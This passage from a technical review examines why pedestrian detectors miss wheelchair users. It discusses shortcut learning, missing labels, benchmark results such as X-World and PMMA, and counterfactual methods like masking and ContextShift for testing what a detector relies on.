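The same happened, less clearly, with groups of people. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers of skin conditions that differed only in some of their starting weights, and compared accuracy by skin type. Sampling noise could explain the variation between classifiers for most skin types, but probably not for one type with 798 test cases ($p = 0.03$). The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. Pedestrian detectors trained with the same code and images might likewise match in average precision but differ in recall on wheelchair users. If so, we could learn little about one detector's recall on wheelchair users by testing another.

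Chance explains only part of such failures. D'Amour and colleagues also tested their 50 networks on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. Accuracy averaged 25.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Because all the networks did almost equally badly, the main cause must be something they shared, such as the training images, the architecture or the training procedure.

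One possible explanation is simplicity bias, which means that standard training tends to produce models that rely on the simplest features that predict the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. A feature that needs only one straight cut is simpler than one where the classes alternate in bands. Its experiments included images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label.

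Four kinds of network learned this task, and all of them used only the digit. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, the networks' scores no longer separated the two classes at all. Shuffling the vehicles had no effect, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4%. In another test, on synthetic data, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while every complex feature predicted it perfectly. The networks still used the simple feature and stopped at about 95% accuracy. Relying on the simple feature can therefore lower accuracy even on data like the training set.

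Geirhos and colleagues trace such preferences to four sources: the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. With the usual classification loss, for example, a network tends to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor, because other features can reduce the loss only slightly further. The architecture can also prevent a shortcut. A convolutional network would not have learned to separate stars from moons by position, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image.

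Simplicity bias is difficult to apply to street images for two reasons. First, the evidence comes largely from artificial data, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute the use of such data to the lack of a rigorous definition of a "feature", and they give a definition and proofs only for networks with a single hidden layer. Second, on natural data, reliance on a feature seems to be a matter of degree. D'Amour and colleagues trained language models that differed only in their random seeds, and found that the correlation between the models' gender associations for professions and American employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

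The other difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which feature of a pedestrian is the simple one. Legs form a simple pattern, a pair of roughly vertical edges, but so does a round head on a pair of shoulders. Simplicity bias predicts that a detector will depend on few features, but not that legs will be among them.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that networks also rely on incidental features when a preference for simple features can't explain it. In their tasks, the intended feature is simple and predicts the label perfectly, while the incidental feature is sometimes wrong. They identified two causes, both of which matter for a dataset that contains a few wheelchair users rather than none.

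One cause is that a classifier needs larger weights to fit more images, possibly because larger collections include more difficult cases. It can keep its weights small by using the incidental feature for the majority and fitting the few exceptions separately. For linear classifiers, there is a proven lower bound on the resulting reliance. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions using the intended features alone, divided by the size needed to fit everyone the same way. If the incidental feature takes the values $\pm 1$, its weight is at least $1 - 2\sqrt{r}$. When the exceptions are few and $r$ is 0.01, that weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the incidental feature then lowers a score by at least 1.6, which is enough to flip a classification made with a margin of 1.

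This is why a few labelled wheelchair users may not repair a real detector, although one was enough in the margin calculation above. That detector had only two signals and no way to fit an exception separately. A large network can learn to recognise the particular wheelchairs in its training images while still relying on legs to detect everyone else. The 503 wheelchair boxes in nuScenes, which may show as few as 13 people, would be easy to fit this way.

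The other cause is limited training time. At the start of training, all examples affect the weights about equally, so the first steps put weight on any feature that usually agrees with the label. In the two-signal example, the first step moves the leg weight about twice as far as the head-and-torso weight. Later steps can undo this, but by then each example has less effect on the weights. Nagarajan and colleagues proved for linear classifiers that the incidental feature's contribution relative to the intended feature's falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. Halving this relative contribution therefore requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 units to 1,000,000.

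The researchers confirmed the effect in neural networks. They started with a dataset in which the incidental feature predicted the correct label half the time, then duplicated the images where the prediction was correct until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. Networks trained on the larger dataset relied more on the incidental feature, even though the added images were all copies. Adding footage of people on foot might likewise make a pedestrian detector rely more on an incidental feature.

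Whether more data helps also depends on what the data contain, according to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026). The paper treats learning as compression, where the best rule has the smallest total length, counting both the rule and the corrections needed wherever it predicts badly. A more complex rule is better only once it shortens the corrections by more than it adds in length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule covering both walkers and wheelchair users is 1,000 bits longer than the leg rule and shortens the corrections by 5 bits for each wheelchair user. The two totals are equal at 200 wheelchair users, which means 300,000 labelled people if one in 1,500 is a wheelchair user. If the dataset has no wheelchair users, the leg rule keeps the smaller total however many walkers the developer adds. Kasetty and colleagues found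 that neural networks changed features in the predicted order on a partly synthetic benchmark.

Recent theoretical papers disagree about whether training itself favours shortcuts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified network learns the incidental feature faster early in training, under a condition on the relative strength of the two features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a nonlinear network trained on small random batches of examples, in a task where the intended feature is a combination of inputs. It also notes that many repair methods rest on tenuous assumptions, including that incidental features are always learned faster.

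*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite result. In its model, training on the whole dataset at once favours shortcuts, whereas training on small random batches favours the intended features. Detectors normally train on small batches, so this would help wheelchair users if it held for real detectors. But the proof assumes that separate parts of the network specialise in separate features. And if no training image contradicts the leg rule, no batch will either.

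Some researchers doubt that training causes the bias towards simple functions. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work that found this bias in untrained networks with random weights and attributed it to the activation functions between layers. If that is right, adjusting the training procedure may achieve little. Labelled examples that contradict the shortcut would still discourage it, because they change which rules fit the data.

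### Why unlabelled wheelchair users are worse than absent ones

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the rule that best fits the training data is the wrong one. If the training images contain no wheelchair users, the detector is underspecified, because a rule that finds them fits the images as well as a rule that misses them. Training may still happen to produce the rule that finds them. When wheelchair users appear in the images without bounding boxes, the failure is structural. A detector that finds them has a higher training loss than one that misses them, so fitting the training data more closely makes the detector worse at finding them.

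In the table for the two-signal detector, the version trained without wheelchair users kept some weight on the head and torso and gave the wheelchair user a score of −0.6. A small change in the signals or the threshold could have led it to detect that person. When the training data included unlabelled wheelchair users, the head-and-torso weight fell to zero and the score fell to −1. The head and torso no longer distinguished pedestrians from background, because some of the people labelled as background had them too.

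Annotators may also box some wheelchair users and overlook others. If they box three in ten, and the detector can't tell the boxed from the unboxed, its loss is lowest when it gives each of them a confidence of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, it would then miss every wheelchair user.

The damage grows with the share of missing labels, which is 100% for a group that annotators never box. When Wu and colleagues deleted half of the boxes, mean average precision was 69.1 with the unlabelled objects treated as background and 74.5 with them left out of training. That gap is about twice as large as the one they found after deleting 30%.

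Missing labels harm a two-stage detector mostly in its second stage. The first stage draws its negative examples at random from a very large number of reference boxes, few of which lie on an unlabelled person. The second stage trains only on the most promising candidates, which include most of the real objects, so unlabelled people make up a larger share of its negatives. Single-stage detectors lack this separation, and *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes two-stage detectors as more robust to missing labels.

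Focal loss and hard-example mining, two common refinements of training, are likely to add to the problem because they concentrate training on the examples the detector gets most wrong. In a fully labelled dataset this is useful, since those examples include signposts and shadows that look like people. But if a wheelchair user is unlabelled, a high pedestrian score for that person also counts as a serious error. Wu and colleagues argue that both methods would therefore strengthen the false signal, and the better the detector had been at finding wheelchair users, the harder such training would push their scores down.

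## How detectors perform on wheelchair users

Beyer, Hermans and Leibe (2016), who were building a robot for a care home, treated it as known in *DROW* that existing detectors found people with mobility aids less reliably than others. They attributed this to how much an aid changes a person's appearance in both camera images and laser scans, but gave no figures. Later studies give figures that seem to conflict. Detectors trained on ordinary image collections score far lower on wheelchair users than on people on foot, while detectors trained on many wheelchair users sometimes score higher on wheelchair users than on people on foot. Differences in images, labels and scoring explain part of the conflict.

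### Detectors trained on ordinary images

Zhang and colleagues built X-World inside CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with 28 pedestrian figures, all on foot. They designed 28 wheelchairs and canes that any of these figures can use, and adjusted the figures' posture and movement to match. They recorded forty hours of simulated travel through five towns in varied weather and light, using four cameras around a car and two carried by pedestrians at different heights. They kept 72,000 images showing 224,951 pedestrians, including 18,803 wheelchair users and 25,575 cane users. About one pedestrian in twelve used a wheelchair, compared with one in 1,500 in the driving datasets that Fernández Llorca and colleagues sampled.

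Detectors can fail on simulated streets for reasons unrelated to wheelchairs, so the researchers also collected 383 real images from 80 public videos, mostly from YouTube. The images show 1,494 pedestrians, including 264 wheelchair users and 209 cane users.

Zhang and colleagues used Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN to also predict each object's outline, pixel by pixel. IoU here measures the overlap between outlines instead of boxes, and AP is an average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. They tested two versions of the detector, one trained on COCO and the other on Cityscapes. Neither had a class for wheelchair users, so detecting one as a person counted as correct. To score one group at a time, the researchers treated people in the other groups as ignore regions. The last two rows of the table show the same detectors after further training on X-World's simulated images.

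| Training data | Test images | AP, people on foot | AP, wheelchair users | AP, cane users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Simulated | 30.2 | 8.9 | 36.0 |
| Cityscapes | Simulated | 19.4 | 1.2 | 24.4 |
| COCO | Real | 48.8 | 22.5 | 69.0 |
| Cityscapes | Real | 35.7 | 4.5 | 53.0 |
| COCO, then simulated images | Simulated | 62.8 | 31.3 | 47.4 |
| Cityscapes, then simulated images | Simulated | 63.0 | 31.5 | 48.0 |

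Before the further training, the COCO detector's AP for wheelchair users was under a third of its AP for people on foot in simulated images, and under half in real images. For the Cityscapes detector, the ratio was about one sixteenth in simulated images and about one eighth in real ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the simulated results that off-the-shelf models cannot handle wheelchair users. That conclusion fits the Cityscapes detector but is too strong for the COCO detector on real images.

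AP depends on false alarms as well as missed people, so an AP of 4.5 doesn't mean that the detector missed 95.5% of wheelchair users. Scoring groups separately also puts small groups at a disadvantage, because false alarms that belong to neither group count against both. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 people on foot and 100 wheelchair users, and a detector finds 80% of each group while raising 100 false alarms on signposts and shadows. Precision is 800/900, or 0.89, for people on foot, but only 80/180, or 0.44, for wheelchair users.

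The small number of wheelchair users can't explain the whole gap in X-World, however, because cane users are also rare there. The simulation has only somewhat more cane users than wheelchair users, and the real images have fewer, yet both off-the-shelf detectors scored higher on cane users than on other people on foot. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high scores on real images to the photographs, which mostly show cane users alone and in the centre. Cane users also stand and walk, so their outlines resemble those of most pedestrians in the training data.

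### Adding wheelchair users to the training data

After further training on the simulated images, the COCO detector's AP rose from 8.9 to 31.3 for wheelchair users and doubled for people on foot. The gap between the groups grew from 21 points to 32, even though AP for wheelchair users rose from 29% to 50% of AP for people on foot. The further training introduced both wheelchair users and the look of the simulator, and the scores don't separate their effects. They do show that a large gap can remain after a detector has trained on thousands of labelled wheelchair users.

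In another experiment, the researchers trained the detector to distinguish eight classes, including people in wheelchairs and the wheelchairs themselves. When the test images showed wheelchair designs from the training set, AP for wheelchair users was 38.0. With new designs it fell by almost a third, to 26.0, while the scores for people on foot and cane users changed by less than a point. New weather made little difference to AP for wheelchair users (37.3). A detector trained on many images of a few wheelchairs may therefore be much worse at detecting people in other models.

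Zhang and colleagues included two-wheeled vehicles as one of the eight classes to help the detector tell them apart from wheelchairs. It still confused the two, both in simulation and on real images. In some real images, it marked bicycles as wheelchairs, marked riders as wheelchair users, or missed wheelchair users entirely. This confusion makes it more plausible that training on unlabelled cyclists lowers a detector's scores for wheelchair users, though the experiment did not test that.

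Canes were even harder to detect, with an AP below 1 in every simulated test. A cane's outline may be only a few pixels wide, so a prediction shifted sideways by the cane's width hardly overlaps it.

The researchers also tested detectors on real images after further training on simulated images, real images or both.

| Further training | COCO: people on foot | COCO: wheelchair users | Cityscapes: people on foot | Cityscapes: wheelchair users |
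|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 22.5 | 35.7 | 4.5 |
| Simulated images | 9.2 | 5.1 | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Real images | 39.0 | 28.2 | 37.6 | 29.4 |
| Both | 38.5 | 30.3 | 37.0 | 30.0 |

Training on simulated images alone made the COCO detector worse for everyone. Its AP for people on foot dropped by about four fifths, so its AP of 5.1 for wheelchair users is due more to the difference between simulated and real images than to wheelchairs. Adding simulated images to real ones raised AP for wheelchair users by 2.1 and 0.6 points. Gains this small could be noise, because the 383 real images were split between training and testing, which left a small test set.

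Further training on real images raised the Cityscapes detector's AP for wheelchair users from 4.5 to 29.4, while its AP for people on foot rose only from 35.7 to 37.6. A general improvement on this kind of photograph would have helped both groups. The detector's task had also become harder, because it now had to label wheelchair users as such and not just as people. Some of the gain may still have come from learning where X-World's annotators drew the boundary between person and chair.

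### Datasets on which wheelchair users score higher

Liu and colleagues obtained nearly the opposite ranking with PMMA. They trained seven detectors on its nine categories of pedestrian and tested them on 5,156 frames. All seven scored higher on people in self-propelled wheelchairs than on pedestrians without aids. The table shows AP for the three best detectors.

| Category | YOLOX | Deformable DETR | Faster R-CNN |
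|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian without an aid | 44.1 | 39.7 | 36.5 |
| Person in a self-propelled wheelchair | 72.2 | 69.5 | 62.2 |
| Person being pushed in a wheelchair | 70.8 | 64.3 | 59.7 |
| Person pushing an occupied wheelchair | 59.9 | 57.6 | 58.5 |
| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 27.3 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| Cane user | 8.8 | 14.0 | 8.7 |

These scores measure whether a detector both finds a person and assigns the right category. If it draws a perfect box around a cane user but labels that person an unaided pedestrian, the box counts as a miss in one category and a false alarm in the other. Liu and colleagues found substantial confusion between these two categories, which lowers both scores. Wheelchairs are easy to recognise, so this kind of error lowers the score for wheelchair users less. A car that only needs to avoid hitting people doesn't have to tell the categories apart, so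 a score that merged all nine would suit it better. Beyer and colleagues did something similar for their robot when they scored its detector a second time without distinguishing wheelchairs from walkers.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the low scores for people pushing empty wheelchairs may come from their resemblance to people pushing occupied ones. A detector would confuse the two if it responded mainly to the chair and only slightly to whether anyone was sitting in it.

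PMMA is also an easy test. It was filmed in one car park on one day, so the footage varies little. The student actors shared three wheelchairs and may sit and move differently from people who use a wheelchair every day. With so few chairs, the test frames almost certainly show chairs from the training frames, whereas X-World's scores fell by a third on new designs. The camera stood on a four-metre pole, where parked cars would hide less of a seated person than they do from a camera on a car. However, the students switched aids during each session, which makes the comparison fairer because the groups differ less in clothing and build than they would on a street.

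The tracking results suggest that training on frames from a recording improves scores on that recording. Liu and colleagues scored trackers with HOTA, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines finding people with following each one correctly. For cane users, every combination of detector and tracker scored below 10 on the test recording that had supplied no training frames, while the best combination scored above 60 on the recording that had supplied some. For wheelchair users, the best score was above 40 on the first recording and above 60 on the second. The recordings also differ in camera position and content, which may explain part of the gap.

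The Bowling Green Vulnerable Pedestrian dataset has more varied images, gathered mainly from the internet, but broader categories. Sharma and colleagues drew 5,932 bounding boxes and put 942 of them in a single "With Disability" class, which covers users of wheelchairs, walkers, scooters, crutches and canes. The other classes are children, elderly people and "Non-vulnerable" pedestrians. They took five detectors pre-trained on COCO, trained them on 1,405 images and tested them on 196. All five did best on the disability class, with average precision from 61.4 to 68.0, compared with 36.5 to 47.8 for the non-vulnerable class.

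Detectors again had to name the right class. Two of them often labelled elderly people as non-vulnerable, but the first author had decided who counted as elderly by judging who looked 50 or older. Visible aids are less ambiguous than age. The test set contains only about 90 disability boxes, assuming they are spread evenly over the images, and there is no separate score for wheelchair users. Sharma and colleagues presented a later version at a 2024 conference with the same images and scores, so it adds no independent evidence. Both versions report that the detectors often missed pedestrians entirely against dark backgrounds, whatever their category.

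High scores in PMMA and the Bowling Green dataset show that detectors can learn to recognise wheelchair users when the training data includes them. These scores don't contradict X-World's low scores for off-the-shelf detectors, because neither PMMA nor the Bowling Green study tested its detectors before training them on images of wheelchair users.

### Newer detectors and vision-language models

Ni and colleagues tested more recent detectors on their thermal images from a street intersection, and their training data included wheelchair users. Fourteen existing models, from the YOLOv6 to YOLOv11 generations and the transformer-based RT-DETR family, reached APs between 79.5 and 88.8. A version of YOLOv8 adapted to thermal images reached 89.1. These scores are averages over twelve classes, including cars, and Ni and colleagues don't report a separate score for wheelchair users.

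A traffic light simulation shows that a detector with high average precision (AP) can still lose people briefly. The light was meant to stay green while anyone with a mobility restriction, including people with luggage or strollers, was still crossing. When the light was allowed to change after a single frame in which no such person was detected, people had enough time to cross in 32.3% of cases. Requiring two such frames in a row raised this to 95.4%, so detectors often lost people for one frame, through occlusion or error, and found them again in the next.

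Detectors have improved slowly on canes since X-World. The X-World team turned the benchmark into a public challenge, and *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots* (Ohn-Bar, 2023) reported a best score of 8% on canes. It also reported that state-of-the-art models still failed on people with mobility aids. The AVA workshop at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, announced another challenge for 2025 with synthetic and real images.

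Vision-language models, which process images and text together, have been tested on other questions. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell manual from powered wheelchairs in photographs already known to show a wheelchair. The best convolutional network was right 92.1% of the time. A small classifier on top of SigLIP 2, a vision-language model whose weights were left unchanged, reached 75.6%. Always answering "manual" would have scored 75.8%, because 147 of the 194 test photographs show manual chairs, but the classifier did identify 61% of the powered ones. Every model recognised powered chairs less reliably than manual ones, and strong blur lowered all the scores.

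Ahmed and colleagues excluded 75 PMMA images because PMMA describes the wheelchairs in them as self-propelled, but the study's annotators judged them to be powered. In PMMA, "self-propelled" may simply mean that nobody is pushing the wheelchair.

Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, studied how 15 models describe people in images. When a prompt mentioned disability, the models speculated more beyond what the image supported. How often a model makes this error does not show how well it detects wheelchair users on a street. Neither study measures recall on wheelchair users.

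### What could explain the gap in X-World

The chair can hide part of the body, a seated person takes up less of the image, and annotators may outline wheelchair users differently. Any of these could lower detection scores for them even if the training data had included many wheelchair users.

Comparing the COCO and Cityscapes detectors helps to separate the effect of training data from the effects of occlusion and image size, because both detectors ran on the same real images. The Cityscapes detector's AP was 27% lower than the COCO detector's for people on foot and 23% lower for cane users, but 80% lower for wheelchair users. Training data must account for much of that difference, although a weaker detector may also lose more on difficult images. The cause need not be a lack of wheelchair users in the training data, because the datasets differ in other ways too. COCO shows people indoors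 and out, many of them sitting, while Cityscapes contains only street scenes and puts cyclists in a separate class.

Differences in outlines could have a large effect on AP. X-World labels a wheelchair as a separate object, so the person's outline presumably leaves it out. Suppose the visible person covers 6,300 pixels and the visible chair 3,700, and a detector outlines both together. The IoU with the person's outline is 6,300/10,000, or 0.63. The prediction counts as correct at thresholds of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 but wrong at the other seven. Even if the detector found every wheelchair user this way, with no false alarms, its AP would be only 30. Cityscapes annotators include carried bags in a person's outline, so a detector trained on their labels may be more likely to include the chair. Liu et al. and Ni et al. avoid the problem by drawing one box around the person and the aid. Reporting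 each group's AP at the 0.5 threshold alone would show how much of X-World's gap comes from outlines.

In PMMA, detectors were still finding people who were partly hidden. YOLOX's average recall rose slightly, from 80.2% for fully visible people to 85.3% for partly hidden ones, and for six of the seven detectors recall changed by less than 8 points. YOLOX's AP nevertheless fell from 56.0 to 13.4, which may be due to false alarms counted against a small group, as in the earlier example. These figures cover all nine categories, and there is no separate figure for people whose own wheelchair hides part of their body.

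In X-World's simulation, the COCO detector did much worse on objects that appeared smaller in the image. Its AP for people and vehicles together was 14.4 for small objects, 54.7 for medium ones and 76.6 for large ones. A seated person covers fewer pixels than a standing one at the same distance, and this alone could lower AP for wheelchair users by many points. Zhang and colleagues did not compare wheelchair users with people on foot who appeared the same size in the image.

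Training data probably explains much of the gap between off-the-shelf detectors' scores on wheelchair users and on other pedestrians, though exactly how much is unknown. A likely reason is that the data lacks wheelchair users. But a gap remained after training on 18,803 simulated wheelchair users, minus those held back for testing, which suggests that their absence is not the only cause.

### An experiment that would isolate the omission

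A controlled experiment would train detectors on two sets of images that differ only in whether some of the pedestrians use wheelchairs. A simulator could produce one set in which a twelfth of the pedestrians use wheelchairs, and a second in which those pedestrians walk instead, with the same routes, cars and lighting. Having them walk, instead of removing them, keeps the number of labelled people the same in both sets.

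Several other things would have to match:

- **Pre-training.** Both detectors should start from weights trained on images without wheelchair users, which COCO can't guarantee.
- **Labels.** Both should use a single pedestrian class and the same rule about whether the chair belongs to the person's box.
- **Chance.** The researchers should train each version with several random seeds, because the seed alone can change the results.
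- **Test images.** These should include new wheelchair designs, and people on foot who match the wheelchair users in size and visibility.
- **Scoring.** Comparing recall at the same number of false alarms per image would avoid AP's disadvantage for small groups.

If the omission is harmful, detectors trained without wheelchair users should have lower recall on them than detectors trained with them, and about the same recall on people on foot. A third training set, with wheelchair users present but unlabelled, would test whether leaving them unlabelled does more harm than leaving them out. Varying their share from one in twelve down to one in 1,500 would show how many examples a detector needs. This experiment could show that the omission lowers recall, but counterfactual tests would be needed to find out whether the detector relies on legs.

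None of the studies above made this comparison, though companies may have done so privately. Zhang and colleagues came closest, and their simulator already has most of what the experiment requires, because any of its pedestrian figures can either walk or use a wheelchair. The remaining step is to train a detector on the same simulated streets, with every figure that used a wheelchair walking instead.

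## How to test what a detector relies on

The low scores for wheelchair users in X-World establish a failure but not its cause. To find out whether a detector relies on a feature, a tester has to change that feature alone and compare the outputs. This is a counterfactual test. If $s(x)$ is the detector's confidence in a person in image $x$, and $x'$ is the same image without the feature, the feature's effect is

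$$\Delta = s(x)-s(x')$$

Testers average $\Delta$ over many pairs of images because any one pair may be unusual. A large average for legs would show that the detector relies on them, but this reliance is harmful only if the drop puts a clearly visible person's score below the confidence threshold.

### Moving objects

A simple test for reliance on context is to put a familiar object in an unfamiliar place. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it into another that showed a living room. They moved it across the room and ran a version of Faster R-CNN at each position. The detector found the elephant in some places, missed it in others and once labelled it a chair, although the elephant's pixels stayed the same. It also stopped detecting some objects that the elephant did not touch and assigned others a different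 class.

The researchers measured this side effect in 29 images by comparing the boxes on the original objects before and after pasting. At 20.6% of positions, the average overlap between old and new boxes fell below 0.5. Much of that happened because the pasted object covered others, but the figure was still 4.5% when it covered none.

Pasting an object into a photograph leaves abrupt edges that a camera would not produce, and Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that detectors may be reacting to these edges. Copying an object to another spot in its own photograph caused similar errors, so unfamiliar combinations, such as an elephant with a sofa, can't fully explain the errors. The pasted edges could still explain all of them.

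### Masking parts of the image

A masking test hides part of the image and measures how the output changes. Rosenfeld and colleagues used one on a partly visible cat that a YOLO detector had labelled a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the detector's box made no difference. When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed it to "dog". This showed that pixels that were not part of the cat, both inside and outside the box, could affect the label.

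To map the influence of every part of an image, a tester can use thousands of random masks:

1. Each mask hides a different set of patches.
2. The detector runs on every masked image.
3. The tester scores how closely its best box matches the original one in position and class.
4. For each pixel, the tester averages these scores over the masks that left it visible.

If the average match is 0.8 when the legs are visible and 0.3 when they are hidden, the detection depends heavily on the legs. D-RISE, a method that Petsiuk and colleagues published in 2021, maps this dependence without access to the detector's weights. According to *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026), D-RISE showed that detectors use background regions.

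A mask also adds a new object to the image. A dark patch over someone's legs may look like a low wall, which people often stand behind in training images, or like nothing in the training data. Masking can also miss a feature the detector uses if another feature can substitute for it. If either the head or the legs is enough on its own for a detection, hiding only one of them at a time won't affect the result.

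When testing how a detector treats wheelchair users, the main problem with masking a walker's legs is that hidden legs differ from a seated body. The two-signal detector described earlier weights the head-and-torso signal by 0.2 and the leg signal by 0.4. If a mask sets a walker's leg signal to 0, meaning no evidence either way, the score is 0.2. This is still positive, so a tester might conclude that the detector can recognize people without seeing their legs. But a wheelchair user has a leg signal of −2 and a score of −0.6, so the detector misses them.

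### Editing one attribute

Image generators can redraw a chosen region to match a text description, so a tester could request the same pedestrian in a different coat or posture. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used a generator to add objects to street images and tested Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text prompt names. The detector's misses clustered in certain parts of the street, even when every added object was a robot. The paper presents this as evidence that location matters more than the kind of object. However, a generator can draw a different robot each time and may draw less convincing ones in some places, so location may not be the only thing that changed.

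If an edit that swaps a walker's legs for a wheelchair also blurs the person slightly, the detector may miss the person because of the blur rather than the wheelchair. In *Putting image manipulations in context*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018) added simulated blur and haze to images of people and found that barely perceptible changes sometimes made detectors perform drastically worse. In the worst examples for one detector, still detecting the person would have meant accepting 1,000 to 100,000 times as many false alarms per image.

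A tester can estimate this error with a sham edit, in which the generator redraws the person in the original posture. Suppose the detector's confidence is 0.90 for the original photograph, 0.80 for the redrawn walker and 0.50 for the redrawn wheelchair user. About 0.10 of the total drop comes from redrawing and 0.30 from the change the tester wanted to study. This assumes the generator draws wheelchair users as well as it draws walkers, which may not hold if its training images contained few wheelchair users.

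### ContextShift

*ContextShift*, a benchmark from June 2026, applies such edits on a large scale. Zlotnikov and colleagues started with 4,952 COCO images and tested five detectors: Faster R-CNN, the single-stage YOLO26M, and the transformer-based Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE. Some edits moved, rotated or resized one object within its photograph, and a separate network filled the hole it left. Others kept the objects in place but replaced the background with a plain colour, a gradient, soft noise or a photograph of a real scene.

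The researchers ranked the real scenes by how strongly each type of scene is associated with each type of object. Let $P(o)$ be the share of images that contain object $o$, $P(p)$ the share that show scene type $p$, and $P(o,p)$ the share with both. Their measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, is

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(o,p)=\frac{\log_2\dfrac{P(o,p)}{P(o)\,P(p)}}{-\log_2 P(o,p)}$$

NPMI runs from −1 for pairs that never occur together to 1 for pairs that always do, with 0 for pairs that occur together as often as expected by chance. If an object appears in 10% of images and a scene type in 2%, they would appear together in 0.2% of images by chance. If they actually appear together in 1%, NPMI is $2.32/6.64$, or about 0.35. Pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

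The table shows averages over the five detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25. For moved, rotated and resized objects, the averages include only the edited object.

| Edit | AP as a share of unedited AP | Change in misses | Change in false alarms | Change in number of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object moved | 0.94 | +16% | −20% | −9% |
| Object rotated | 0.57 | +94% | +6% | −30% |
| Object shrunk | 0.81 | +106% | −18% | −19% |
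| Object enlarged | 1.05 | −9% | +5% | +5% |
| Plain colour background | 0.95 | +13% | −41% | −16% |
| Gradient background | 0.91 | +20% | −37% | −17% |
| Soft noise background | 0.82 | +32% | −52% | −28% |
| Real scene as background | 0.86 | +162% | −47% | −38% |

The last row averages the paper's separate figures for each detector. The summary gives the change in misses for moved objects as −16.4%, but the paper's figures for the five detectors average +16.4%, so the minus sign appears to be a mistake.

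Rotating or shrinking an object also changes how it looks, so those rows are weak evidence about reliance on context. The rows for moved objects and new backgrounds are better evidence. With real scenes as backgrounds, misses rose by between 90% (Deformable DETR) and 227% (Faster R-CNN). These increases are relative, so a detector that originally missed 10% of objects would miss about 33% after a 227% increase. AP fell much less, partly because false alarms also declined.

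The 227% figure comes from 1,079 images with one object each. In a test that also included images with several objects, misses of the edited object rose by 24% to 72%. People are one of the 30 object classes in the single-object test, but the paper reports no separate result for them.

Zlotnikov and colleagues also checked whether the detectors had given missed objects too little confidence or had produced no suitable box for them. They counted an object as having a candidate if any box with a confidence of at least 0.01 overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5. They then compared the loss of candidates with the loss of confidence.

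On the least compatible fifth of real backgrounds, the share of objects with a candidate fell by 22.5%, while average confidence in objects that kept one fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the threshold almost to zero recovered only some of the missed objects. The researchers conclude that an unfamiliar context mainly prevents detectors from forming candidates. The pattern is weaker for artificial backgrounds. With soft noise, the share of objects with a candidate fell by 8.4% and confidence fell by 6.3%.

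The 0.01 minimum makes this distinction less clear. A correct box with a confidence of 0.005 counts as no candidate, so an extreme loss of confidence looks the same as a missing box. The confidence average also excludes every object that lost its candidate, and those may be the objects whose confidence fell furthest. For a developer, though, a missing box and one with confidence below 0.01 have much the same consequence, because a threshold low enough to keep the second would also let through a great many false alarms.

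Detection was best when the object and scene occurred together about as often as expected by chance. Candidates fell by 9.9% on the most compatible fifth of backgrounds, compared with 3.6% on the middle fifth. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn patterns of lighting, scale and position for familiar scenes, which a pasted object may violate.

Pasting artefacts could explain some of these results. The standard procedure slightly blurs each pasted object, which is risky given what Pezzementi and colleagues found about blur. But the researchers repeated the test with five levels of blending, including pasting without blur, and the overall pattern stayed the same. They also sorted 36,335 objects in unedited photographs by NPMI. In the least compatible fifth, detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects than in the middle fifth. Editing can't explain that result, although objects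 in unusual scenes may also be smaller or harder to see.

Another check suggests that changing the background has a large effect of its own. When the researchers ranked backgrounds using only the spelling of their names, which is unrelated to what they look like, misses still rose by 40% to 126% on average. Some of that increase may come from losing the original scene and some from the pasting itself.

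### When relying on context helps

A detector that ignored context completely would probably be worse at finding people who are far away or partly hidden. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the surroundings can provide evidence when an object is too small or too hidden to provide enough itself. Kattakinda and Feizi (2022), who created *FOCUS*, a dataset for testing image classifiers in unusual settings, similarly note that people use context when an object is unclear but don't need it when the object is clearly visible. They object to classifiers that use context indiscriminately, but don't regard every use of it as spurious.

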